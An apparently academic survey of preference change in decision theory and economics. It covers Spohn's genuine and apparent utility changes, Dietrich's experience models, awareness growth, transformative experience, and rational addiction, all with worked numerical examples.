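Spohn thinks genuine changes are everywhere. Appetites for food, sex, movement and sleep change as people grow up and age. Habit also changes tastes. Spohn himself hated beer until he was 35 and then learned to like it. People get bored with things they used to want, and curiosity leads them to try things that they then come to want. Teachers shape their pupils' motives and character as well as passing on knowledge. He also lists addictions, phobias, fashions and what he regards as travesties of education, such as talking people into desires, planting longings they do not notice, and brainwashing.

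The same kind of cause can produce either a genuine or an apparent change in intrinsic utilities. A drinker may learn from an advertisement that a beer contains less alcohol, or the advertisement may make him want the beer more without giving him any information. Drugs can distort beliefs and alter desires.

Rules such as conditionalization and the reflection principle govern changes of belief. Spohn sees nothing comparable for genuine changes of utility, only everyday experience and some rough generalizations from psychology. He excuses decision theorists for neglecting these changes only because they are usually slow and so seldom matter in short-term decisions. The lack of a theory is no excuse when someone is planning her own life, because the model only has to represent how she expects her own utilities to change.

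If a man of thirty is certain that he will always love sailing, his model will contain that certainty, however naive it is. But his probabilities for his later tastes should depend on evidence, like any others, and that evidence includes the fifty-year-olds he knows who have sold their boats.

### A tree of decision situations

When the sailor consulted the surveyor, her two later choice points differed only in how likely she thought the boat was to be sound, and her utilities were the same at both. To represent a genuine change, a model has to allow the utilities to differ too.

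Spohn adds a variable, Δ, that the agent has beliefs about. Its values are the decision situations she might be in when she next has to choose. Each situation δ has its own probabilities, utilities and set of later situations, and the nesting continues until the last action in the model. With four occasions for choice and two possible situations following each, the tree already contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision situations.

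The agent's present probabilities for these situations may depend on what she does now. When causes other than observation can change her probabilities and utilities, no general rule relates the later ones to the present ones. The modeller has to specify the later ones based on what the agent expects.

A strategy now consists of a present action, $a_0$, and a strategy for going on from each δ. If the agent takes every later valuation at face value, the expected utility of strategy s is

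$$EU(s) = \sum_{\delta \in \Delta} EU_\delta(s(\delta))\,P_{a_0}(\delta)$$

where $EU_\delta$ is expected utility as she would calculate it in situation δ.

Suppose a woman will spend the next year in either the town or the country, and will then settle permanently in one of them (worked here). With her present tastes, settling in town is worth 10 and settling in the country 4. If she comes to love country life, the town will be worth 3 and the country 9. She puts the chance of that change at 10% if she spends the year in town and 50% if she spends it in the country. The year itself is equally pleasant either way.

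She expects to settle wherever she then prefers. A year in town therefore has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9, and a year in the country has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so she should stay in town. Her first choice depends on how likely each action is to change her, even though the example includes no evidence about the town or the country.

### One scale for several selves

The calculation adds a 10 from one self to a 9 from another, and it isn't obvious that the two numbers are on the same scale. A person's preferences fix her utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could double the changed self's utilities, to 6 for the town and 18 for the country, and she would make the same choices. But the year in town would come to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 18 = 10.8 and the year in the country to 14, so the recommendation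 would reverse.

Moving the zero point can do the same. If we add 2 to each of the changed self's utilities, the year in town comes to 10.1 and the year in the country to 10.5.

Spohn acknowledges that his theory needs utilities with a common unit and a common zero. The agent needs this common scale to weigh the possible situations against one another, but not to predict what each later self will do, since each prediction uses only that self's own utilities. Spohn says the assumption doesn't worry him, and he expressly declines to defend it.

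One possible defence is to find things whose value the change doesn't affect. Suppose the woman's attitudes to good health and chronic pain will stay the same whatever happens to her taste for towns, and that health is worth 20 to her and pain 0. These can serve as fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water. If, after the change, she would be indifferent between living in the country and a gamble with a 45% chance of health and a 55% chance of pain, then living in the country would be worth 0.45 × 20 = 9 to her.

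Assuming that the fixed points stay the same seems reasonable for a local change, such as learning to like beer. It seems much less reasonable for severe depression, in which almost everything may come to matter less. Choices alone would not show that the fixed points had moved, because someone who cared half as much about everything would still make the same choices.

Much can depend on the fixed point, as in the model of sympathy in Dietrich (2012), *Modelling change in individual characteristics*. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each receives 2 units of money if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 3. A player's utility in a round is his own money plus s times the other's, where s is his current sympathy, between 0 and 1. Once s exceeds 1/2, cooperating gives him more utility whatever the other player does.

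Mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 2s to a player with sympathy s, so its value rises from 2 to 4 as he goes from indifferent to fully sympathetic. This comparison assumes that a unit of his own money is worth the same to him at every level of sympathy. If we instead divide all his utilities in a round by 1 + s, he makes the same choices in that round, but mutual cooperation is worth 2 at every level of sympathy (worked here). Whether he gains by becoming more sympathetic therefore depends on which scale we use.

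Choices between early and late rewards could determine which scale to use if the player ranks whole histories of the game in the same way throughout, as Dietrich assumes in the example. After a genuine change, however, the earlier and later selves may rank whole histories differently, and may therefore favour different exchange rates. The agent can still use the rate that seems right to her now. This would fit Spohn's theory, which already relies on her judgement of which situations are better to decide from. But it would not give her a neutral scale, and her later self might reject the rate she chose.

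### How experiences change a person

Spohn takes the course of a change from what the agent expects, whereas Dietrich asks what form the change could take. Dietrich represents a characteristic, such as sympathy or a taste for wine, by a number he calls the person's state. He defines an experience very broadly, as anything that can change this state, from a child's smile to the onset of puberty.

The state alone doesn't determine how an experience will affect a person. Suppose a very altruistic person has an experience that reaffirms her altruism. Her level of altruism stays the same, but a later disappointment may reduce it less than it would have before. Dietrich therefore adds a "constitution", which includes the state and whatever else affects how the person will respond to later experiences.

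In his simplest model, a constitution consists of a state s and a strength x, and an experience consists of a target state t and a strength y. The experience moves the state to a weighted average of the two and makes the constitution stronger:

$$s' = \frac{x\,s + y\,t}{x + y}, \qquad x' = x + y$$

Suppose a player with sympathy 0.2 and strength 3 experiences a kindness with target 1 and strength 1 (our numbers). His sympathy rises to (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.4, and his strength to 4. A second, identical kindness raises his sympathy only to 0.52, because his past now has a weight of 4/5 rather than 3/4.

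Dietrich derives this model from three main axioms:

- Attraction: each experience has a target state, and it moves a person to the target or part of the way there, wherever she starts.
- Indoctrination: if the same experience is repeated without end, her starting point ceases to matter, and so does any single experience that comes afterwards.
- Attraction-Consistency: if two experiences have the same target and one has the stronger effect on some person, it never has the weaker effect on another. A similar condition applies to how strongly people in the same state resist experiences.

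None of these mentions the order of experiences, but the first two already imply that order makes no difference to where a pair of experiences pulls someone, provided that any two experiences can be combined into one. Write ef for experience e followed by f. The proof compares two ways of grouping the same long sequence:

$$e\,(fe)^n f = (ef)^{n+1}$$

Repeating an experience does not change its target, so the right-hand side has the same target as ef. On the left, the initial e and final f matter less as n grows, so the target approaches that of fe. The two sides are the same sequence, so ef and fe must have the same target. With Attraction-Consistency and a further technical condition, order makes no difference at all. Additional conditions requiring a sufficiently rich range of experiences and constitutions leave only the weighted-average model, up to relabelling.

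Dietrich says that the results can be read either as a reason to ignore order or as a warning that anyone who thinks order matters must give up an axiom. Boredom, one of Spohn's standard causes of change, supports the second reading. A listener's liking for a song might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 over the first ten hearings and fall to 0.2 by the hundredth. If every hearing moved her liking toward the same fixed target, it could not rise and then fall. So either the hundredth hearing is a different kind of experience from the first, or Attraction fails. Dietrich calls Attraction plausible but not universal, and notes that his framework leaves out effects that fade with time.

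His models also cover changes that are not fundamental. Dietrich calls a change fundamental only if it alters someone's preferences over outcomes described as fully as possible. A drinker may enjoy Bordeaux more after years of practice and yet rank complete lives, including all the wine she drinks in them, as she always did. If a wider frame includes her past drinking, the change in what tonight's bottle is worth to her is also only apparent by Spohn's definition. Some economists hope to treat every change of taste this way.

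Strohmaier and Messerli define fundamental change by the structure of the agent's mind. It occurs when she gains, loses or alters a preference that no other preference, together with her beliefs, grounds or justifies. New information can therefore cause a fundamental change. In their example, a sociable person receives a letter about the death of someone he loves and loses his interest in company, although he has learned nothing about parties that would make them less worth attending.

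This case shows why it matters how a belief produces a change. The mourner's new belief changes him without giving him a reason to value parties less, whereas the diner who hears about the refrigerator gains a reason to value the dish less. Spohn's 2009 definition of extrinsic change would group the two together, because it covers any preference change that beliefs cause. His 1999 definition of genuine change fits the mourner better, since the mourner need not have learned a fact about parties that a wider frame would contain.

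Strohmaier and Messerli also propose that people change their fundamental preferences only when an experience is intense enough. Two students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both witness a patient's tragic death, an experience of intensity 7 that pulls them towards physics. Doyle's commitment to his preference is 6, so his preference changes. Paris's is 8, so she still prefers medicine. Commitment differs from strength of preference. Most people have only a weak preference for $1,010 in the bank over $1,000, but it would take an extraordinary experience to reverse it.

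The difference between the threshold rule and Dietrich's weighted-average model shows when experiences accumulate. Under the threshold rule, two experiences of intensity 4 leave Doyle unchanged unless they also weaken his commitment (worked here). Under the weighted-average model, each would have changed him a little. His preferences before and after the patient's death are not enough to determine which rule is right.

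### When the frame itself grows

All these models describe changes within a fixed set of possibilities. But someone who acquires a new concept can draw distinctions that she couldn't draw before, so her new utility function assigns numbers to histories that her old one did not cover.

Spohn considers the simplest case, in which the agent adds a variable or divides an old one more finely, at no cost. If z is the new distinction and P′ and U′ are her probabilities and utilities afterwards, a purely conceptual refinement with no bearing on her values should satisfy

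$$\sum_z P'(v,z) = P(v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U'(v,z) = U(v)$$

The left equation keeps the total probability of each old history the same. If it fails, she must also have learned something about the old variables. If the right equation fails, the new distinction either has brought drawbacks or matters to what she values.

Suppose a birdwatcher is 70% sure that the bird in the hedge is a small warbler. She then learns to distinguish willow warblers from chiffchaffs, which look almost identical, and splits the 70% into 40% and 30%. If she doesn't care which she sees, she satisfies both conditions. If she now much prefers willow warblers, she violates the condition on utilities, as the diner did when she first heard that mushrooms can spoil. Like the diner, she had no earlier attitude to the new distinction, so it is not clear that the change is either apparent or genuine.

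Spohn argues that a free conceptual refinement with no bearing on values is never harmful, for the same reason that free observation is never harmful. He cannot imagine a purely conceptual change that an agent should regard as unfavourable. He offers no general verdict on cases where the agent loses old concepts or its values change. His decision trees also cannot represent a frame that gains variables, because he assumes the same variables in every decision situation.

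Economists have studied a wider class of cases under the name "growing awareness". Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, also consider new possibilities that fall under none of those the agent had already thought of. They propose that she keep the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose a doctor gives probability 0.6 to a patient having flu and 0.4 to a cold, then hears of a new virus and gives it probability 0.2 (our numbers). She should divide the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2, which gives 0.48 for flu and 0.32 for a cold. If she later rules out the virus, conditionalization returns her probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

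Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) contains a similar principle that also covers desires. When someone becomes aware of more possibilities, her new attitudes, conditional on the old possibilities, should match her old attitudes.

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Anna Mahtani (2021) gives a case in which the probability ratios cannot all stay the same. A guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant he has considered, so he also thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or a tenant. Then it occurs to him that there may be another tenant. If he still thinks the landlord and Bob are equally likely, he must now think a tenant is more likely than the landlord, unless he gives no probability to the singer being the other tenant. One could reply that only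 the ratio between the landlord and Bob needs to stay the same, but we would then need a way to tell which of the old descriptions are basic.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to the two merely being good friends, although he was already aware of both possibilities. This objection seems to refute reverse Bayesianism as a universal rule. The rule still holds where the new possibility does not affect the relative likelihood of the old ones, which is close to what Spohn meant by a purely conceptual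 change.

Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's preferences among risky prospects involving familiar consequences stay the same, so their theory excludes genuine change. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), they let the agent assign some probability to discovering a consequence she can't yet describe. This fits Spohn's remark that one can anticipate new concepts only in an unspecific way.

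### Learning what something is like

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that seem to both inform and change a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like to have it, and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, for the first time is a small example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul calls an experience that does both transformative in the full sense, and her main example is having a first child.

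In Spohn's terms, what the new parent learns produces an apparent change, and the change in her core preferences is genuine. In an example constructed for this report, a woman's model contains only "child" and "no child". She thinks there is a 60% chance that she would find life with a child rewarding, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would find it wearing, worth −5. Having a child is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. She prefers to remain childless, which is worth 6.

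She has a child anyway and finds the life rewarding. She also comes to care more about family, so this life is now worth 14 to her. In the original model, the utility of having a child has risen from 4 to 14. Learning alone would have raised it to 10, and the change in values alone to 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6.4. As with the mushrooms, how much of the rise we attribute to each depends on which we consider first. Either alone would have raised it above 6, the utility of remaining childless, so we can't attribute the reversal of her preference to only one of them.

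The figure of 10 is what a rewarding life with a child would be worth to someone who knew what it was like and still had her old values. A person can taste durian and otherwise go on wanting what she wanted before. The new parent may never both know what parenthood is like and have her old values, because she changes during the same months in which she learns what it is like. If we ask her afterwards what her former self would have thought of it, she has to answer from memory, and her present values may affect what she remembers.

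What an experience teaches an agent and how it changes the agent's values are distinct by definition, but the agent may be unable to tell them apart by introspection. Evidence from other people helps a little. Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regretted parenthood. These parents know what parenthood is like, so that knowledge alone does not make everyone glad to have had children. Their values may also have changed, though in some other direction.

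Paul would object to the numbers in the example. She holds that before the experience, someone cannot learn from imagination, testimony or science what it will be like for her, and so cannot assign the outcome even an approximate value. If that is right, the initial 4 was not an average over possibilities the woman had in mind, and she resembles the diner who had not considered that mushrooms might spoil. Learning what parenthood is like would then give her a new concept as well as new information, and that concept would matter to her values from the beginning.

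Unlike the other woman, the prospective parent knows that there is something she doesn't know. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, 2015) distinguishes the character of an experience from its value, and argues that testimony and similar experiences can be evidence of its value even for someone who cannot imagine its character. A variable with the values "rewarding" and "wearing" requires only evidence of this kind. The part of the change that comes from learning can therefore count as apparent, even if the woman could not have described in advance what she would learn.

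There is also some evidence that the barrier is not limited to transformative experiences. Mathony and Messerli found no systematic difference between experiences likely to be transformative and others in how well people predict their future happiness. This counts against Paul's claim that imagination fails in a special way for transformative experiences. But the finding doesn't help us tell learning from genuine change, because someone who mispredicts her happiness may have misjudged the experience or may have come to enjoy different things.

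Testimony has the same limitation. Richard Pettigrew suggests that a prospective parent use reports from people like her. If 40% of them put the utility of having children at 2 and 60% put it at 4, her expected figure is 3.2. Yoaav Isaacs (2020), in *The Problems of Transformative Experience*, objects that such an average presupposes a common scale for different people, the same difficulty that arises in comparing a person's earlier and later selves. Even with a common scale, parents give their reports after the experience has both informed and changed them. In the example above, an accurate report from the woman's later self would be 14. She would learn from it what having a child will be worth to the person she becomes, but not whether it would be worth 10 to her as she is.

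## Whether every change of taste can be redescribed as new information

The new parent's report does not show how much of her enthusiasm came from learning and how much from a change in her values. On a more radical view, all of it came from learning, as does every other change of taste. *Logic of change, change of logic* (van Ditmarsch, Hill and Majer, 2009) notes that it is controversial whether every change in fundamental desires can be reduced to a change in belief. One argument for the radical view uses only arithmetic.

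### A hidden variable for any change

Suppose the utility of some option falls from 1 to 0 for no apparent reason. We add a variable Z with two values, g and h, and stipulate that the agent's probability for g has dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, whichever option she takes (worked here). Let x be the option's utility if g holds and y its utility if h holds. We need

$$0.75x + 0.25y = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25x + 0.75y = 0$$

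The solution is x = 1.5 and y = −0.5. For a change from any old utility u to any new utility u′, it is

$$x = \frac{3u - u'}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{3u' - u}{2}$$

A single hidden variable can account for changes in the value of all the options at once. When the woman came to love country life, her utility for the town fell from 10 to 3 and her utility for the country rose from 4 to 9. We can assign the town a utility of 13.5 under g and −0.5 under h, and the country 1.5 under g and 11.5 under h. Her change of taste can then be redescribed as learning that h is probably true, with her probability for h rising from 1/4 to 3/4.

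We can also specify evidence that would lead to the discovery. Let e be an observation with probability 0.1 if g holds and 0.9 if h holds. Conditionalizing on e lowers her probability for g from 0.75 to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.225) = 0.25, as required.

So someone can always write down a wider frame in which only beliefs have changed. If that were enough to make a change merely apparent, no change would be genuine, so the wider frame must be one the agent really has. She must distinguish the values of the omitted variable, have some view of how likely they are, and care which one holds. Freshness meets these conditions for the diner, who would sniff the mushrooms or pay for an inspector's report. The woman who moved to the country could tell us nothing about Z, because it has no content beyond the two letters.

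This requirement assumes facts about an agent's attitudes beyond the choices she makes. Many economists have denied this. On their view, preferring one thing to another just means never choosing the second when the first is available. Two models that fit all her choices would then be equally correct. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, hold instead that preferences are mental states that cause choices, so a model can fit the choices and still misdescribe the person. Spohn's distinction seems to need at least this much realism about the mind.

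Even an invented frame has consequences we can check. In the example, e had a probability of 0.3. If she had learned that e was false, her probability for g would have risen to 0.675 / 0.7, or about 0.96, and the option's utility to about 1.43. The story therefore implies that she used to think it 70% likely that she would come to value the option more, and we can ask her whether she thought so.

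The more confidently she expected the fall, the stranger it is to explain it as learning. Her utility before learning must equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities she might have afterward. So if she was 99% sure that learning would take the utility from 1 to 0, she must have seen a 1% chance that it would rise to 100. If she was certain of the fall, positing a hidden variable can't explain it as learning by conditionalization.

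### Whether some preferences rest on nothing further

A defender of the radical view could reply that agents do have a further frame behind every preference. Richard Bradley points out that people want wealth, good looks and health in most circumstances, but not where having them would make others envious enough to kill them. He says that even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

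Strohmaier and Messerli answer with a regress argument. If every preference rested on another, the chain would be infinite or circular. They rule out an infinite set of separately stored preferences because a brain has finite storage. A circular chain would not justify anything. It would be odd to justify preferring a career in philosophy to one in finance by a preference for thought over money, and then to justify preferring thought over money by the preference for philosophy. They also point to tastes that people don't justify any further, such as preferring the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. A happy childhood memory of a second-hand book may have caused this preference, but it doesn't provide another preference that this one follows from.

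Their argument is compatible with Bradley's observation, because a preference can depend on beliefs, in the sense that some news would destroy it, without being derived from those beliefs and a deeper preference. But it shows only that some preferences have no further ground at a given time. It leaves open whether those preferences ever change, and two influential economists argued that we should assume they don't.

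### Stable tastes and household production

George Stigler and Gary Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people. In their account, people value the things they produce by combining market goods with their own time and skill, rather than the market goods themselves. Economists call this process household production. When someone's skills or income change, or when prices change, she will buy different goods even though her utilities for what she produces have stayed the same.

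Music is one of their examples. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a taste developing. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill, so that a later hour yields more appreciation than an earlier one did. Suppose t hours of listening at skill S produce an amount tS of appreciation, and an amount M of appreciation is worth 4√M to the listener (our numbers). Each hour costs her 1 in other things she could have done. She chooses t to maximize

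$$4\sqrt{tS} - t$$

Her best choice is to listen for t = 4S hours a week, where S is her skill, which gives 4 hours with a skill of 1 and 8 hours with a skill of 2. Her utility for appreciation has not changed, but someone who recorded only the hours would conclude that she likes music more than she used to.

Heroin works in the opposite direction. The commodity is euphoria, and each use makes later euphoria more expensive to produce. Heroin use rises only if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that users cut back on euphoria only a little as its cost goes up. Suppose an amount M of euphoria is worth −4/M, each dose costs 1, and t doses produce tS (again our numbers). The best choice is t = 2/√S. If past use cuts S from 1 to 1/4, the user goes from 2 doses to 4 and his euphoria falls from 2 to 1, although his utility function has not changed.

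Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a stable desire for social distinction. A jacket with shoulder pads looks the same as it did in the 1980s, but it no longer distinguishes the wearer. A style has to be new in a way that others will approve of to do that, so styles have to keep changing.

Stigler and Becker's approach is easiest to defend as a rule for research. An economist can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed, but an explanation based on skill implies further predictions, for example that music lessons will increase listening. They offered stable tastes as a hypothesis about the world that nobody could prove directly, and defended it by its results, claiming that "no other approach of comparable generality and power is available".

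Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model with changing preferences is typically more general, because it includes stable preferences as a special case. Stigler and Becker must therefore mean that their approach explains enough with fewer assumptions. But their approach has to assume a stock of euphoria capital and a particular shape of demand. Bradley similarly objects that the changes of belief needed to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

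Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, add that redescribing every change of taste as learning is less psychologically realistic, because it keeps the agent's utility function fixed by attributing a much more complicated mind to her. We have to divide the options very finely and give her beliefs and preferences about all of them. Her attitudes must also change over time exactly as Bayesian learning requires.

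Another reply is based on what causes the change. Heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences are realized, so Strohmaier and Messerli would be surprised if it left all fundamental preferences untouched. They make the same point about brain damage, sleep deprivation, pregnancy and growing up. This makes genuine change plausible, but it cannot show that a particular change is genuine, because learning changes the brain too. We would need some reason to think that the drug changed the user's desires directly rather than by changing their beliefs.

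Assuming that tastes stay fixed still helps prevent hasty explanations. Strohmaier and Messerli concede that someone convinced that tastes change might never have considered that people follow fashion to distinguish themselves socially.

Even where Stigler and Becker succeed, the redescription need not involve new information about music or heroin. The listener's skill has grown, but she may have foreseen this perfectly. If we had asked her at the start what eight hours of music would be worth to her with a skill of 2, she could have given the figure she gives now. Her belief about her present skill has changed, so the change in the narrow frame is apparent by Spohn's definition, even though no discovery caused it.

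### Addiction with fixed utilities

Becker developed the heroin example into a full theory with Kevin Murphy in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In each period, a person's utility depends on her current use c of the addictive good, a stock S of past use, and her consumption y of other goods. The stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ. In discrete time,

$$u(c_t, S_t, y_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)S_t + c_t$$

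She knows how the stock builds up and plans her consumption over her whole life, discounting later utilities at a constant rate. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes her worse off at any given level of use but also increases her gain from using more now.

In an illustrative example constructed for this report, smoking today is worth 3 to someone who has never smoked, and abstaining is worth 0. After years of smoking, smoking is worth −2 to her and abstaining −8. She is now worse off whether or not she smokes, but the advantage of smoking over abstaining has grown from 3 to 6. All four values are fixed throughout, and only her stock of past use has changed.

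Spohn instead describes the economic literature on addiction as based on a law of utility change, which gives the agent's present utility for a good as a function of her past consumption of it. He regards drug addictions as intrinsic changes of utility, and what he jokingly calls an addiction to Windows as an extrinsic one. Other desires explain the growing attachment to Windows, since people want it more and more because ever more applications need it, not because Windows itself becomes more appealing.

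Becker and Murphy's account and Spohn's can use the same four utilities. We can read them as one utility function of smoking and past use, or as two utility functions of smoking alone, with the second replacing the first after years of use. The smoker's choice on a given day doesn't show which reading is correct.

A smoker's ranking of whole lives may show whether her intrinsic utilities have changed. Becker and Murphy's smoker ranks complete histories of consumption the same way at twenty and at forty, unless she learns something. Suppose instead that a smoker at twenty prefers a life in which she smokes until forty and then quits to one in which she never quits. At forty, with no new information about health or withdrawal, she reverses the ranking. Including her past smoking in the description of outcomes does not explain the reversal, because both lives already specified it. If her ranking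 stays the same, her stronger craving is compatible with constant utilities over outcomes that include past smoking.

Spohn's treatment of time supports using whole histories as the test. He counts any change in the relative weights an agent gives to the stages of a long-term plan as a change in intrinsic utility. Suppose a smoker always gives full weight to the current day and half weight to every later day (our numbers). Quitting lowers her utility by 6 on the day she quits and raises it by 10 the day after. Today, she values quitting tomorrow at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. Tomorrow, she will value quitting that day at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. So she intends to quit and then doesn't, though she has learned nothing overnight.

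### What the cigarette data test

Economists tested rational addiction by looking for signs that smokers plan ahead. A simplified version of the model (worked here) shows what they were looking for. Let last year's smoking be the whole stock, and let utility in year t, before paying for the cigarettes, be

$$a\,c_t - \tfrac{b}{2}c_t^2 + k\,c_t c_{t-1} - m\,c_{t-1}$$

Here k measures how much past smoking increases the value of smoking now, and m is the harm it does. If $p_t$ is the price in units of utility and β the weight given to next year, the best plan satisfies

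$$c_t = \frac{a - \beta m}{b} + \frac{k}{b}\,c_{t-1} + \beta\frac{k}{b}\,c_{t+1} - \frac{p_t}{b}$$

The demand equation for a smoker who ignores the future would have no term for next year's consumption. A planner smokes less now if she expects to smoke less next year, for instance because a tax is coming. Dividing the coefficient on next year's smoking by the coefficient on last year's gives the discount factor β, so researchers should also be able to estimate from the data how heavily smokers discount the future.

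Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy estimated an equation of this form in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994), using annual cigarette sales per head in American states from 1955 to 1985. Unrecorded factors may affect smoking in several neighbouring years, so they used past and future prices to isolate the effects of past and future smoking on current smoking. Both effects were positive. A permanent price rise of 10% reduced smoking by about 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, as one would expect if smoking today increases smoking tomorrow. But their estimates of β ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.65, which would mean that smokers discount the future at annual rates of more than 50%.

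Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi ran a cleaner test in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using monthly data and tax increases that state legislatures had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Smokers cut down before the price went up, which is strong evidence that they look ahead. Gruber and Köszegi then showed that smokers with time-inconsistent preferences, like the one who keeps postponing her decision to quit, would do the same. They estimated that the best tax on a packet would be at least a dollar higher if smokers are inconsistent in this way.

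Chris Auld and Paul Grootendorst cast doubt on the earlier method in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004). They applied the standard equation to aggregate data on goods that nobody considers addictive, and it appeared to show that people were rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges. Their simulations showed that when consumption of a good changes slowly from year to year, this year's figure resembles both last year's and next year's, and researchers using the method can easily mistake this resemblance for planning.

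We can't tell from these estimates whether addiction is an apparent or a genuine change of taste. They test whether smokers anticipate later consumption. Someone who expects her utility function to change, and who evaluates later consumption with the function she will have then, solves the same equation as someone with one fixed function that includes past use. Even with perfect data, the coefficients would be the same in both cases.

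Gruber and Köszegi also discuss more relevant evidence. Smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit, and some look for ways to restrict their own later choices. A person who pays for such a restriction probably expects to rank the same plans differently later. That change in ranking would be genuine by Spohn's standard. Her underestimate of how hard it is to quit, however, could be an ordinary false belief, and correcting it would then be learning.

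### Bradley's three models

Bradley examines Becker's thesis that expected utility with fixed, universal tastes is a general framework for explaining behaviour. Bradley compares three models of preference revision that differ in how much of the agent's mind they hold constant, and shows what one gives up with each. He uses Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns both a probability and a desirability to every proposition.

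The first two, classical conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning, apply the familiar rules for revising beliefs. Either can lower the value of the diner's mushroom dish by making her less sure that the mushrooms are fresh. But both hold her desires for fresh and spoiled mushrooms fixed, so neither can represent a genuine change in them.

The third model, generalized conditioning, allows the desirabilities to shift as well. Divide the possibilities into exclusive cases $A_i$ that together cover everything, and write p and v for the old probabilities and desirabilities and p\* and v\* for the new ones. The new desirability of a proposition X, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, presents the rule, is

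$$v^*(X) = \sum_i \big[v(XA_i) + v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,p^*(A_i \mid X)$$

Each case carries its own gain or loss in desirability over to X, in proportion to how likely that case now is given X. When beliefs do not change, the rule reduces to

$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \big[v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\big]\,p(A_i \mid X)$$

The diner is still 90% sure that the mushrooms are fresh but now values fresh ones at 5 instead of 10, so the rule gives 7 + (5 − 10) × 0.9 = 2.5, the same figure as before.

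The rule is right only if the agent's preferences within each case stay the same. Suppose the cases are "dinner contains mushrooms" and "dinner contains no mushrooms". A diner who has tired of mushrooms may now rank every mushroom dinner lower. But if she preferred risotto to an omelette when both contained mushrooms, she should still prefer the risotto. If that preference has also reversed, this division of cases does not capture everything that has changed.

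With a fine enough division, however, the restriction disappears. Bradley shows that for any earlier and later pair of probability and desirability functions, some division makes the later pair the result of generalized conditioning. We can take the most detailed possibilities as the cases and assign each its new values directly, but the rule then predicts nothing. Generalized conditioning can therefore represent any change, whatever its source, much as the hidden-variable construction could turn any change into learning. The claim that a particular agent followed the rule has content only if we choose the cases for some independent reason and then check that her preferences within them have stayed the same.

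In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley describes preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than of working out what fixed desires and new information jointly imply. This seems right for the woman deciding where to settle. She might consider the same facts about the town and the country for weeks before concluding that quiet matters more to her than company. It would be artificial to insist that she either discovered a hidden fact or underwent a change in taste.

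If we doubt that any preferences are fundamental, we can still keep a version of the distinction between genuine and apparent changes. Strohmaier and Messerli point to Bradley's idea of desire-driven attitude change, in which a change of desire alters an agent's network of attitudes. We can ask whether a change in the network began with a belief or a desire even if no preference in it is fundamental.

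### How one changed preference affects others

Grüne-Yanoff argues that generalized conditioning is unrealistic, leaves out an important way in which preferences change, ignores relevant information in the agent's existing preferences, and can lead to misleading advice when we add a measure of similarity. He restricts the comparison to changes that start with one preference between two options and involve no change in belief, and he admits that this largely disadvantages a model designed for richer inputs.

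His main example is a person who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus, she comes to prefer the Chinese to the Afghan. To stay consistent, she must change something else. She could rank the restaurants:

- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Generalized conditioning needs new desirabilities for all three restaurants as input, so we must already know how her one new preference affects the others before we can apply it. Grüne-Yanoff considers this unrealistic because people often begin with a single changed comparison. He thinks the model omits the change mechanism that leads from that comparison to a new ranking.

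Grüne-Yanoff prefers a model by Sven Ove Hansson that works directly with pairwise comparisons. It follows a principle of conservatism, under which an agent should keep her old preferences unless she has reason to give them up. He defends this principle on the grounds that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve the results of reasoning the agent may have forgotten, and that long-term plans depend on some stability. The first two rankings above each reverse two of the agent's original three comparisons, while the last reverses all three, so Hansson's model rules out the last. The first two remain tied, so the model only reduces the ambiguity.

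The desirability functions also don't show gaps in a person's preferences. One agent may have compared the Afghan restaurant with the Bangladeshi and the Bangladeshi with the Chinese, but never the Afghan with the Chinese. Another may have made all three comparisons. The functions assign both agents the same desirabilities, although the first has fewer commitments to preserve when she changes her mind.

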